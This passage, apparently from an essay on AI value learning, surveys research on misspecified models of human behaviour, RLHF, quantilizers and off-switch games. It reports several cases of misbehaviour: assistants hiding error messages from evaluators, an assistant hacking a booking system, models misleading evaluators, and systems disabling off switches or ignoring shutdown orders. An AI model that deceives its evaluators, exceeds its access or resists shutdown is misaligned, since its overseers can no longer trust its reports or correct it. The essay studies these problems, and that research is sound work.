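The best-fitting answer can still be badly wrong about something it was not fitted to. Owhadi and colleagues describe a learner that wrongly assumes its data follow a bell curve. It will correctly learn the average and the typical spread, but its estimate of the chance of a result six standard deviations from the average can be too low by a factor of 14 million. They admit that this case is extreme and that a moderate amount of data would expose it, but a milder error in the chance of rare events could be hard to detect.

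They also prove that arbitrarily small changes to a model can reverse its conclusions, which they call brittleness. In one example, a learner estimates the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 from a single measurement of 0.5. With an ordinary model, the estimate is 0.5. The altered model makes measurements in a tiny interval around 0.5 almost impossible unless the average is close to 1. The two models give nearly the same probability to every event, but the learner with the altered model concludes that the average is close to 1. Hong and colleagues constructed their person with the heating dial in much the same way.

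This kind of brittleness arises only with precise measurements of a continuous quantity. Owhadi and colleagues describe Bayesian inference as robust when there are only finitely many possible outcomes. For example, a bag holds 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. If someone draws a coin and gets ten heads in a row, the probability that it is the biased coin is about 91 per cent, and miscounting the bag as 100 coins hardly changes the answer.

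Small errors can still add up over a long record. In another of their examples, a learner estimates how likely a quantity is to exceed some threshold, and no prior in the allowed class gives an estimate above 0.5 before the data arrive. If the models may misstate the probability of each observation by a factor of g in either direction, the highest possible estimate after n observations is

1 / (1 + g^(−2n))

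With g = 1.025, an error of 2.5 per cent, 200 observations raise this to 0.99995. The hedge failed through nearly the same arithmetic. If g were 1, every model would give the data the same probability, so no such error could mislead the learner, but the learner would also learn nothing. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, reached a more reassuring result by measuring errors differently. He compares the log-probabilities that two models give to the data the learner observed, averaged over the prior. By this stricter measure, the altered model in the brittleness example is far from the original, because it makes the observed measurement a billion times less likely for nearly every possible average. Sprungk proves that when the model's error is small by this measure, the posterior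 changes at most in proportion to it.

The constant of proportionality grows as the average probability of the data under the prior falls, which normally happens as the record gets longer. Sprungk concluded that a posterior can become more sensitive to errors as it concentrates on fewer possibilities, and Cvetković and Lie (2025) proved lower bounds in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* which show that in general it will. A learner that has become confident after watching someone for years is therefore more sensitive to a small error in its behavioural model than one that has watched them for a week.

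### Learning less when no model fits

Tempering slows the collapse by raising the probability of each observation to a power between 0 and 1 before the learner updates. With a power of 0.1, 200 observations count as 20, and the odds between the two wrong models are about 2.7 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. But the odds still reach 22,000 to 1 after 2,000 observations, and the learner still ends up favouring the wrong model that fits best. Tempering also slows learning just as much when the model is right.

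A better learner would learn less only when the model fits badly. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) do this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* by making the learner infer the noise parameter β of the Boltzmann model along with the reward. The inferred β is high if some reward explains what the person did, and low if none does, because the behaviour then looks random under every reward. At β = 0, all rewards predict the behaviour equally well, so the learner keeps its prior. A robot can also treat a low β as a signal to stop and ask.

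They tested this on a robot arm that moved a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot could represent preferences for smooth motion, staying close to the table and staying away from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When the researchers asked them to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right reward with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no way to represent, it had low confidence in every reward.

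In another experiment, twelve people pushed a robot's arm to correct it while it was moving. For corrections the robot could not represent, estimating β led to behaviour significantly closer to what people were trying to teach than a fixed β did. For corrections it could represent, there was no significant difference. People also reported fewer unwanted changes to parts of the task that were already right when the robot estimated β. The robot still did not learn what people wanted in the cases it couldn't represent, but its wrong guesses did less damage.

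The method failed when a wrong reward happened to fit the demonstrations. From a different starting position, some people who kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues warn that this will happen more often as robots consider a wider range of rewards, because some reward will then explain almost any single demonstration. They suggest that much more varied input from people would eventually expose the mistake.

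Observing more behaviour of the same kind would not correct the errors in the sensitivity theorems, because those theorems assume that the learner's model can reproduce everything the person does. The fit is therefore perfect, and confidence stays high however wrong the inferred reward is. The learner that misjudged Alice had the same problem for most of the nine days, even though it was already estimating how noisy she was. Six days of waiting look like the consistent behaviour of someone who doesn't care, so the learner had no reason to suspect its model until she wrote the paper, although it could have found out sooner by asking her.

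## Relying on richer kinds of human feedback

The learner could have found out more by asking Alice whether she wanted to finish her paper than by watching her put it off for six days. People also compare options, correct a machine's movements, rate its work, stop it and explain what they want. Some researchers propose combining all of this evidence with demonstrations of the desired behaviour, so that the inference no longer depends on a single behavioural model.

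The example of the person who walks to the closed café shows how this could help. A learner that assumed the person knew the café was closed inferred that the walk alone was worth 2 to them, when its true value is −1. Suppose the learner asks them to choose between staying at home and walking to a café that is certainly closed. With β = 1, they choose to stay at home 73 per cent of the time, while the inferred reward predicts 12 per cent. Ten answers would usually expose the error.

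### Treating all feedback as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how a learner can interpret many kinds of feedback with one formula. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Each option c stands for a course of events ψ(c), which has a total reward R(ψ(c)). The person chooses c with probability

P(c) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′)))

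where the sum runs over all the options c′ that they had. This is Boltzmann rationality again, applied to feedback instead of ordinary actions.

For example, someone switches off a cleaning robot as it rolls towards a house of cards. They could either press the switch, which stands for everything the robot had done so far followed by standing still, or do nothing, which stands for the path the robot was about to take. Suppose the learner initially assigns equal probability to carrying on being worth 3 more than stopping and to it being worth 3 less. With β = 1, the person would press the switch 95 per cent of the time if carrying on is worse, and 5 per cent of the time if it is better. Once they press it, the learner's probability that carrying on is worse rises from 50 to 95 per cent.

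The set of options matters for language too. An instruction to keep out of the water allows a robot to stand still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The formula accounts for this by comparing the instruction with others the person could have given. The choice between kinds of feedback is also informative, since a person who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it.

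Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. This assumes that, for any given reward function, errors in different pieces of feedback are independent. In their experiments, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at the start, when the learner knew little, and comparisons became more useful later.

### A behavioural model for every kind of feedback

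The formula is itself a model of human behaviour, and its details differ for each kind of feedback. For example, Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people praise or punish a robot based on what they expected of it. Someone may scold a robot that usually does well and praise one that usually does badly for the same average performance, so a learner that treats this feedback as scores would get contradictory information about identical behaviour. The learner can also be wrong about which options the person had, for example if it assumes they could reach the off switch when they couldn't. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

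Combining different kinds of feedback can make a harmless error harmful. When all the evidence is of one kind, a wrong noise parameter β only rescales the inferred reward. Suppose a learner watches how often someone goes to the café rather than staying at home, and also asks them whether they would rather visit the park or stay at home. The café is worth 2 more to them than staying at home, and the park 1.5 more. Their visits to the café fit β = 1, but they are more careful when they answer questions, with β = 2, so they choose the park 95 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers a value of 2 for the café and 3 for the park, so it recommends the park, although the person prefers the café. Either kind of feedback alone would have given the right order for the two options it covered.

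### Tests with misread feedback

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) tested how far other kinds of feedback can compensate when the learner misinterprets one kind. Its algorithm learns from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals at once. A neural network estimates the reward for each action in each state and the uncertainty of that estimate, and training adjusts the network to maximise the probability of all the feedback.

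Each kind of feedback has its own formula. Demonstrations and comparisons follow Boltzmann rationality. For ratings, the algorithm assumes that people judge the total reward of a stretch of behaviour with some noise and then sort it into one of five grades. For stop signals, it assumes that a supervisor loses patience as mistakes accumulate, and stops the agent at each step with probability

1 − exp(−λ × accumulated loss)

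The loss measures how much worse the agent's actions were than the best ones available, with older mistakes counting for less. The parameter λ is the supervisor's strictness. If λ is 1 and the accumulated loss is 0.5, there is a 39 per cent chance that the supervisor stops the agent.

Different kinds of feedback complement each other. In a small grid world, demonstrations made the learner confident about the reward along the expert's path but gave it little information about the reward elsewhere. Ratings identified the goal, and stop signals mainly marked the places to avoid.

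Baur and colleagues tested misspecification by changing how the simulated people behaved while the learner kept its old assumptions. The demonstrator became almost random, with a true β of 0.1 where the learner assumed 10. Comparisons also became almost random, ratings noisier, and the supervisor much more lenient than the learner assumed. In each of three grid worlds, the learner had one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, and 256 stretches of behaviour that the supervisor could stop. The table gives the learner's score, where 100 is about the best possible and 0 is the result of acting at random.

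| What the learner misreads | That kind alone (cliff / sparse / trap world) | Together with the three other kinds (cliff / sparse / trap world) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 47 / 20 / 43 | 90 / 90 / 92 |
| Demonstration | 15 / 10 / 43 | 38 / 50 / 73 |
| Ratings | 30 / 30 / 36 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Stop signals | 29 / 20 / 46 | 100 / 90 / 100 |
| All four | – | 43 / 50 / 54 |

With correct assumptions and all four kinds of feedback, the learner scored 100, 100 and 95. A wrong assumption about the comparisons, ratings or stop signals therefore lowered its score by at most about 10 points, as long as its other assumptions were correct. Each score is an average over ten runs, with standard errors of up to 17 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

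Misreading the demonstration was much more damaging. In two of the worlds, it was about as bad as misreading everything. A learner that had only comparisons and ratings scored 92, 82 and 90, so ignoring the demonstration would have been better. Because the learner mistook almost random steps for an expert's, one demonstration outweighed hundreds of other pieces of evidence. Baur and colleagues point out that the learner could estimate the noise parameters along with the reward, as Bobu and colleagues' robot did. A demonstration that conflicted with all the other evidence should then lose much of its influence.

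Some of the benefit of combining kinds of feedback came from having more feedback in total. When the researchers fixed the total at 64 pieces and divided them among the kinds in use, all four kinds together scored only 62 in the cliff world, while demonstrations and ratings scored 99. In three control tasks, including landing a spacecraft, all four kinds together did about as well as the best single kind.

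The simulated people in these tests followed the same formulas the learner used to model them, with only the parameters changed. Their feedback was noisier or more lenient than the learner's model assumed, but none of them misunderstood what the agent had done. Baur and colleagues leave the systematic biases of real people to future work.

### Asking about what people overlooked

A learner can also ask about gaps in what people have taught it. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget to keep it away from a laptop. A standard learner would conclude that they don't care about the laptop. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, because people tend to control whatever they are paying attention to. The robot then names the feature it is unsure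 about and asks for new demonstrations.

They tested this with twelve people and a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, the quality of the inferred reward rose by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed people what it had learnt. But the gain depended on changing the behavioural model to assume that people attended mainly to a feature once the robot had named it. Without this assumption, the quality fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature. When the researchers made the same assumption in all three conditions, the results no longer differed significantly.

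Comparing movements takes less physical effort than guiding a robot arm. In the later study *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had the robot keep its beliefs about well-taught features, discard its beliefs about neglected ones, and ask people to choose between movements that differed in the neglected features. In simulation, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. In a study with twelve people, discarding the unreliable beliefs significantly improved the inferred reward, as did telling people which feature to focus on. Doing both worked better than doing either alone.

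Throughout the user study, the robot had the correct diagnosis of which features people had neglected. In simulation, where it had to infer which features were neglected, it sometimes discarded good information about a feature that people had taught well, and did worse until it had asked enough questions to replace that information. Focused questions also don't show how people trade features off. If people think only about the laptop, their answers don't reveal how much they would tilt the cup to avoid it. In simulations with one neglected feature, focused questions improved the learned reward at first but made it worse as the answers accumulated.

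### When evaluators see only part of what happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, people choose the better of two outputs, a learner infers a reward function from their choices, and the model is then trained to maximise it. These comparisons avoid some of the difficulties of demonstrations. The person's options are known, and there is no need to model how the person plans, because the person only judges results. If evaluators see everything that happened and are Boltzmann-rational, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every course of events up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

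Evaluators often see much less than that. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages from an evaluator who sees only a log of the work. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough, they rate a failed installation with a clean log above one that shows an error, so the assistant learns to hide its errors. An evaluator who is too suspicious may take a short log as a sign that the assistant skipped a step, so the assistant learns to produce long logs that the evaluator would rather not read.

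Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF must lead to deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if the policy that looks best to the evaluator is not truly the best one. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. The trained policy looks better than the truly best policy but earns less true reward, so its apparent reward minus its true reward must be larger. This difference equals the evaluator's average overestimate of outcomes minus their average underestimate. Compared with the truly best policy, the trained policy must therefore increase the overestimates, which is deceptive inflation, or reduce the underestimates while earning less true reward, which is overjustification.

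Evaluators' mistakes have also distorted training in practice. In an early experiment, people watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes this case along with 2024 work by Wen and colleagues, in which language models misled people who had limited time or expertise into thinking that answers and programs were better than they were. Dragan, apparently referring to the same research, said in her 2024 talk that RLHF improved a model according to human evaluators while its true performance got worse. The researchers could measure this because they knew the true reward for the task.

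### Modelling what evaluators believe

If a learner knew what evaluators believed, it could treat their feedback as a judgement of what they thought had happened, rather than of what actually happened. Dragan describes an assistant that has to book a table at a full restaurant. It hacks the booking system and replaces an existing reservation with one in the user's name. The user sees that they have a reservation and gives a thumbs-up.

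Suppose an honest booking is worth 5 to this user, a hacked one −5 and no booking 0. The user thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a reservation like this involved hacking, so its expected value to them is 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 5 = 4.5. A learner that assumes the user saw everything will infer that the hacked booking is worth 4.5.

A learner that knows the user's beliefs avoids this mistake, but it learns only the weighted average of the two values. It cannot tell whether an honest booking is worth 5 and a hacked one −5, or an honest one 4 and a hacked one 14. The reward is not identifiable, just as the learner could not separate the value of the walk from the value of the drink.

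Lang and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of the software assistant. They examined four cases in which standard RLHF led to a wrong policy, and a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors, because a successful installation looked the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, since the same ambiguity was present in that case.

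When no such ambiguity remains, they prove that a sufficiently small error about the evaluator's beliefs causes an at most proportional error in the inferred total rewards. Like Hong and colleagues' guarantee, this one excludes cases in which very different rewards fit the same feedback, and its constant of proportionality can be large. Suppose the learner already knows from another source that an honest booking is worth 5, and the user puts the chance of hacking at 5 per cent. If the learner knows this probability, it correctly infers that a hacked booking is worth −5. If it assumes 10 per cent, it infers 0, and if it assumes 15 per cent, it infers about 1.7. These errors are large because the user gives so little thought to hacking that their feedback contains little information about it.

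In a realistic setting, nobody could write down the probability that an evaluator gives to every possible course of events. Lang and Forré describe beliefs more simply, as a list of features, each with a number for how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. When someone judges a program, the features might include whether it is valid and whether it has a security flaw. Suppose the evaluator values validity at 2 and a security flaw at −10. If they miss the flaw in a valid program, they give it a score of 2 instead of −8. If they miss every flaw, their scores are consistent with any value for flaws, so even a reward function that favours flaws fits perfectly.

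A single program whose flaw the evaluator notices removes this ambiguity. The evaluator gives it −8, so the learner infers that a flaw is worth −10. It can then work out that the first program is also worth −8, although the evaluator gave it 2. But the learner must know which flaw the evaluator missed. If it assumes that the evaluator saw both, it has to reconcile scores of 2 and −8 for two programs with the same features. Averaging the scores gives −3 for each program, and only −5 for a flaw.

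Lang and Forré also prove that the learner can describe the world with different features from the evaluator's, as long as its model "covers" the evaluator's model. The learner's model does this if, for any values the evaluator might have, some setting of it gives every outcome its true worth and also reproduces the evaluator's feedback. If this condition holds and the learner's model leaves no ambiguity, the learner infers the right total reward for every outcome.

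These two requirements can conflict, because a model that covers many possible evaluators may also let more rewards fit the feedback. In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator wants a robot hand to press a button but watches from below, so mirror-image positions look the same. If the learner's model values each position separately, it covers the evaluator's model, but the learner may reward pressing the button in one position and penalise it in the mirror image. Requiring mirror-image positions to have the same value removes this ambiguity, and the learner's model still covers the evaluator's.

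Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model in practice by using a capable AI model's internal representations as the features, since researchers have found many human concepts in them. The beliefs would come from an adapted version of the same model, perhaps one instructed to think like a typical evaluator. They call this step the most speculative part of their proposal, because such an instruction may change the model's output without changing its internal representations in the same way. The model might also represent evaluators as noticing flaws that they miss, since Liu and colleagues found that language models overestimate how rational people are.

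### Errors that different kinds of feedback share

The benefit of adding more kinds of feedback depends on how their errors are related. If four kinds of feedback each give an estimate of the same quantity, with independent errors of about 1, the average of the four is typically off by about 0.5. If all four estimates are too high by 1 for the same reason, the average is also too high by 1.

The user with the hacked booking makes the second kind of error. They prefer the reservation to having no table, give it five stars, don't stop the assistant, and thank it afterwards. A learner that multiplies the probabilities treats these responses as independent evidence. Suppose it is deciding whether a hacked booking is worth 4.5 or −4.5. One comparison with having no table favours the wrong answer by 90 to 1, and a second, equally strong piece of feedback raises the odds to about 8,100 to 1. Because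 all the feedback agrees, it gives the learner no evidence that its model is wrong.

Errors that differ between kinds of feedback at least produce a conflict, but the learner has to notice it instead of just averaging the feedback. Suppose the learner has watched the café-goer on some afternoons when the café was closed, and has an equal number of answers to the question about the closed café. Multiplying the probabilities gives the walk a value of about 0.3, which fits neither the behaviour nor the answers and still has the wrong sign. With ten times as many afternoons as answers, the value is about 1.6. The learner would do better to find out why the behaviour and the answers disagree, which would lead it to the person's belief that the café was open.

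More feedback won't settle every conflict in the evidence about what a person wants. Bob the smoker might accept every cigarette he's offered but say every morning that he wants to quit. The learner can tell that his words and his choices imply different rewards, but not which of them reflects what he wants. His words are also behaviour that the learner has to interpret, so it still needs an assumption about the mistakes people make.

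Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap feedback from people who see part of what happened with expensive feedback from people who see all of it, which would make false beliefs easier to correct. In the restaurant example, a few evaluators who checked the booking system's records would be enough to reveal that something was wrong. They also suggest letting evaluators question the AI system about what it did, but they describe finding out what a system really knows as an unsolved problem. If nobody can check a system's work, every kind of feedback on it may rest on the same false belief.

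## Optimising an inferred reward cautiously

Someone can accept the sensitivity theorems and still infer rewards from behaviour, as long as no system simply maximises the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate themselves suggest "policy optimisation algorithms that conservatively assume that the reward may be misspecified". Such algorithms don't need the inferred reward to be right, but they need something else to rely on, usually a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the truth, or a baseline of behaviour that people already consider acceptable.

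### Planning for the worst candidates

A cautious system has to know which parts of its reward function it can't trust. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how it could work this out when a designer has written the reward by hand. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function with lawns and paths in mind, and the robot later comes across lava. If it takes the reward literally, it drives through the lava, because nothing in the function penalises doing so.

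Their robot instead treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she was more likely to write a reward function if it led to good behaviour in the places she was thinking of:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the true reward that the robot would earn in those places by following the written reward, and β measures how good a designer Alice is. Since those places contained no lava, a true reward that penalises lava explains her choice just as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava while becoming fairly sure about grass. If it plans for the less favourable possibilities, it goes round the lava.

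Suppose a system that plans this way must choose between a bold act and a cautious one, and has three candidate rewards, A, B and C.

| Candidate | Value of bold act | Value of cautious act | Probability at first | Probability after a mistaken update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.0999 |
| C | −100 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

At first the bold act has an expected value of −1.6 and the cautious act 2.9, so a system that maximises expected reward chooses the cautious act. But learners with wrong models tend to grow confident as they get more data. Suppose this system nearly rules out C, which is the person's true reward. The bold act's expected value is then about 9.8 and the cautious act's about 3.0, so the system takes the bold act.

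A worst-case planner compares the lowest value of each act, −100 for the bold act and 2 for the other, and rejects the bold act whatever the probabilities are. This works only if C is in the set. Without C, the lowest values are 8 and 3, so the worst-case planner chooses the bold act too.

The comparison also needs a common reference point. If we subtract 200 from the reward for both acts under A, the bold act still scores 7 higher under A, and no behaviour could reveal the change. But the lowest values are now −190 for the bold act and −197 for the cautious one, so a worst-case planner chooses the bold act. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions one remedy, measuring each candidate's rewards relative to some baseline, though somebody then has to choose the baseline.

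Worst-case planning can be far too timid. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of a robot that avoids every unfamiliar patch of red floor in case it is lava. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy with the highest value of

λ × (average over all candidates) + (1 − λ) × (average over the worst few per cent)

where λ is between 0 and 1 and each candidate counts in proportion to its probability. Designers can choose a low λ for a car that meets a strange object on the road, and a higher one for a vacuum cleaner that meets a strange pattern on the carpet. Even for a car, Brown and colleagues warn against ignoring the average altogether, since the car might then never merge onto a busy motorway.

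However, BROIL relies on the probabilities that a wrong behavioural model distorts. In the example, C initially accounts for all of the worst 5 per cent, where the bold act scores −100. After the mistaken update, C accounts for only 1/500 of it. The bold act now averages 7.8 over the worst 5 per cent and the cautious act 3.0, so BROIL chooses the bold act for every λ. It would reject the bold act only if λ were low and it evaluated only about the worst 0.2 per cent.

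Ignoring the probabilities solves this problem, but the designers must still decide which candidates to include. Including only those that fit the data is not enough, as the case of Tom shows. He hates the gym but feels great relief on leaving. Every reward that fits his evenings at the learner's wrong discount factor of 0.98 favours the gym, so worst-case planning over those rewards sends him there too. The designers could add all the rewards that fit at 0.99. But if people's feelings can be arbitrarily strong, some of these rewards make the gym arbitrarily bad when judged at 0.98, and the system would never suggest it to anyone, including Maya, who enjoys the route. Limiting how strong feelings can be avoids this. The same limit would keep the original error in proportion to the mistake about discounting, so worst-case planning still needs assumptions about what people can want.

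### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a method that limits the harm without a list of candidates. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system whose task is to make money on the stock market, with no requirement to avoid causing a crash. A quantilizer starts from a baseline, such as the trades a human trader would make. It ranks them by the inferred reward and picks at random from the best fraction q (the best tenth if q = 0.1).

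Let p(a) be the probability of action a under ordinary behaviour, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. The best fraction has a total probability of q. Picking within it multiplies the probability of each action there by 1/q and reduces all the others to 0, so no action has a probability above p(a)/q. Therefore

expected harm ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) h(a) = (1/q) × (expected harm of ordinary behaviour)

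If one ordinary trade in 100,000 causes a crash that costs 1,000,000, the expected harm of an ordinary trade is 10. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected harm of at most 100 per trade. A system that maximises profit might always choose a trade that causes the crash, with an expected harm of 1,000,000 per trade.

The bound doesn't depend on the inferred reward, so it holds however wrong that reward is. The system has to predict accurately what people do, but it doesn't have to know why they do it or which of their actions are mistakes. Quantilizers therefore suit the problem that the sensitivity theorems describe, since a learner can predict people perfectly and still infer the wrong reward.

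*When to use quantilization* explains why the method is hard to improve on. The bound fails if a strategy makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as usual, because all the hidden harm might lie in that action. Among strategies that stay within this limit, the quantilizer earns the most inferred reward. A system that instead maximised the inferred reward minus a penalty for unusual actions would tend to settle on a single action, which might be the harmful one.

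If we replace h(a) with the good that an action does, the same calculation shows that a quantilizer can do at most 1/q times as much good as ordinary behaviour. It only takes actions that people sometimes take, so it cannot invent the new strategies that ambitious value learning is meant to make possible. The bound on harm also weakens when the system chooses repeatedly. Ten separate choices with q = 0.1 could make a harmful combination up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as usual.

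*When to use quantilization* adds that the method suits tasks in which the effects missing from the reward are only harmful. Human traders may also do good that the reward misses, for example by making dull trades that keep the market stable. A quantilizer might drop these trades because they earn little, and the bound doesn't cover that loss. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

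The examples that Skalse and Abate cite for their recommendation mostly concern side effects. One, by Krakovna and colleagues (2018), subtracts a penalty from the reward when an action makes other states harder to reach than if the system had done nothing. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 5 for driving through a house of cards and 4 for going round it. The robot can't rebuild the cards, so if it drives through, it can no longer reach any state in which they are standing. A penalty of 3 for this reduces the reward for driving through to 2, so the robot goes round even though its reward function doesn't include the cards.

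But a penalty of this kind also applies to useful changes. Scrambling an egg can't be undone, so a large enough penalty would stop a robot from making breakfast. The penalty also works only if doing nothing is a sensible baseline, which it isn't for a car in moving traffic.

### Waiting for permission

A system that is unsure whether an act is good could also propose it and let the person decide. Researchers model this with assistance games, in which a person and an AI system share the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The system treats the person's actions, including any attempt to stop it, as evidence about the reward.

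Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when such a system would leave its off switch working. The system can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch it off. Being off is worth 0.

Take the bold act with the original probabilities. Acting at once is worth −1.6. If the system waits, a person who never makes mistakes allows the act under A and B and stops it under C, so waiting is worth

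0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.4

This also beats the 2.9 from the cautious act. The researchers proved that waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the system thinks the act could be either good or bad.

The mistaken update nearly removes this advantage. Acting at once is now worth about 9.79 and waiting about 9.80. If the person decides wrongly 1 per cent of the time, the value of waiting falls to about 9.70, so the system acts without permission and the person loses 100. With the original probabilities, waiting for the same person would have been worth about 8.2, and the system would have waited. A wrongly confident learner therefore stops deferring when the person most needs to correct it.

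A system is sometimes right to override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a system with a wrong model of human behaviour may treat a competent adult the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, for several models of imperfect people, that a system will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what they want. The proof includes cases where outcomes are scored on several separate scales, so the link between uncertainty and deference doesn't depend on putting all of a person's values on one scale, a practice Spizzirri objects to in assistance games.

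### When the uncertainty runs out

The uncertainty that makes a system defer may not last. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute on this point between MIRI and Stuart Russell's alignment group at Berkeley. One example is a system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The system has a reason to pay attention to people only until it learns the colour, and it was never uncertain about whether to make paperclips.

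Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The system defers because it expects to learn something from the person's decision. When it has nothing left to learn, it behaves exactly as if it had a single reward function, the average of the remaining candidates. Shah makes a similar objection to relying on uncertainty about the reward. A capable system might stop deferring before it has finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the system can learn about the reward elsewhere, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

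Defenders of assistance games can reply that a system which has learnt the right reward no longer needs correcting, so fully updated deference is dangerous only if the system started without the true reward among its candidates or wrongly ruled it out. This seems right, but it means that assistance games still need a good behavioural model. They give people a chance to correct the system while it is learning, which is valuable if people use that time to find the errors.

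*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with no such period. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game.) A system can take a safe path worth 1, or a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer's sign error makes the system value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty system takes the risky path whatever the person says, and ignores an order to shut down, because it values being off at 0. The error therefore leads to a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, or 2.5 on average. Since the system can never gain more than 2, the person would be better off without it.

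If the designers hard-code the system to obey the shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe path and switch the system off if it goes the other way. The expected value is then 0.9. But a faulty system that can avoid the places where the order works will do so. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes a correctly functioning system shut down as well. Giving it a reward exactly equal to what it would lose by shutting down fails if avoiding the button brings even a slight benefit. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the reward function and the rest of the system are wrong.

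Less dramatic errors can also make a system ignore people. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that infers what a slightly irrational person wants from their orders. With a correct model, it eventually did better than a robot that always obeyed, because it learnt to ignore mistaken orders. When its model left out features the person cared about, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than the obedient robot. When its model included irrelevant extra features, it obeyed more often than it would have with a correct model, and still did better than the obedient robot. This favours giving a system too many features rather than too few.

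Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had it seen no others. A robot with an adequate model nearly always would. If the robot often would not, it continues to obey. This improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were. But Carey describes a system that can't tell a good action from a bad one. It predicts the person perfectly and passes the test, but then always takes the bad action, so it never shuts down if shutting down was the good action.

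Recent work makes assistance games more realistic but still assumes that much of the model is right. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the person's preference can change from round to round, so the system has to keep learning it, but each preference must still come from a fixed set of possibilities. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) lets people consider the system's beliefs when they decide how to act. What the system should learn from an action then depends on everything the person might have done with other goals, which gives it more ways to misread them. The paper also assumes that the person and the system start with the same known probabilities. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a similar assumption about how people err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*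 notes that such shared knowledge is unlikely in real applications. These papers strengthen the case that a system with the right uncertainty will defer, but that case doesn't cover a system whose uncertainty is wrong.

### The price of caution

Designers could keep a system less certain than its evidence justifies, so that it keeps deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that extra uncertainty made the system more willing to defer but less useful, because it became worse at judging which action to propose. The loss was greater when the system had more actions to choose from. Such caution is therefore likely to reduce usefulness most in the large, open-ended tasks for which people want ambitious value learning, and developers will be tempted to omit it.

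The three-candidate example shows roughly when caution is worthwhile. If A is the true reward, the cautious act gives up 7 of the 10 that the bold act would earn. If C is true, it avoids a loss of 100 and gains 2. Leaving B aside, the cautious act is better on average only if the probability of C is above 7/109, or about 6 per cent. A system that refuses every act that would be disastrous under any candidate will repeatedly give up reward in this way, even when that candidate is almost certainly false.

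## Are the theorems' worst cases likely in practice?

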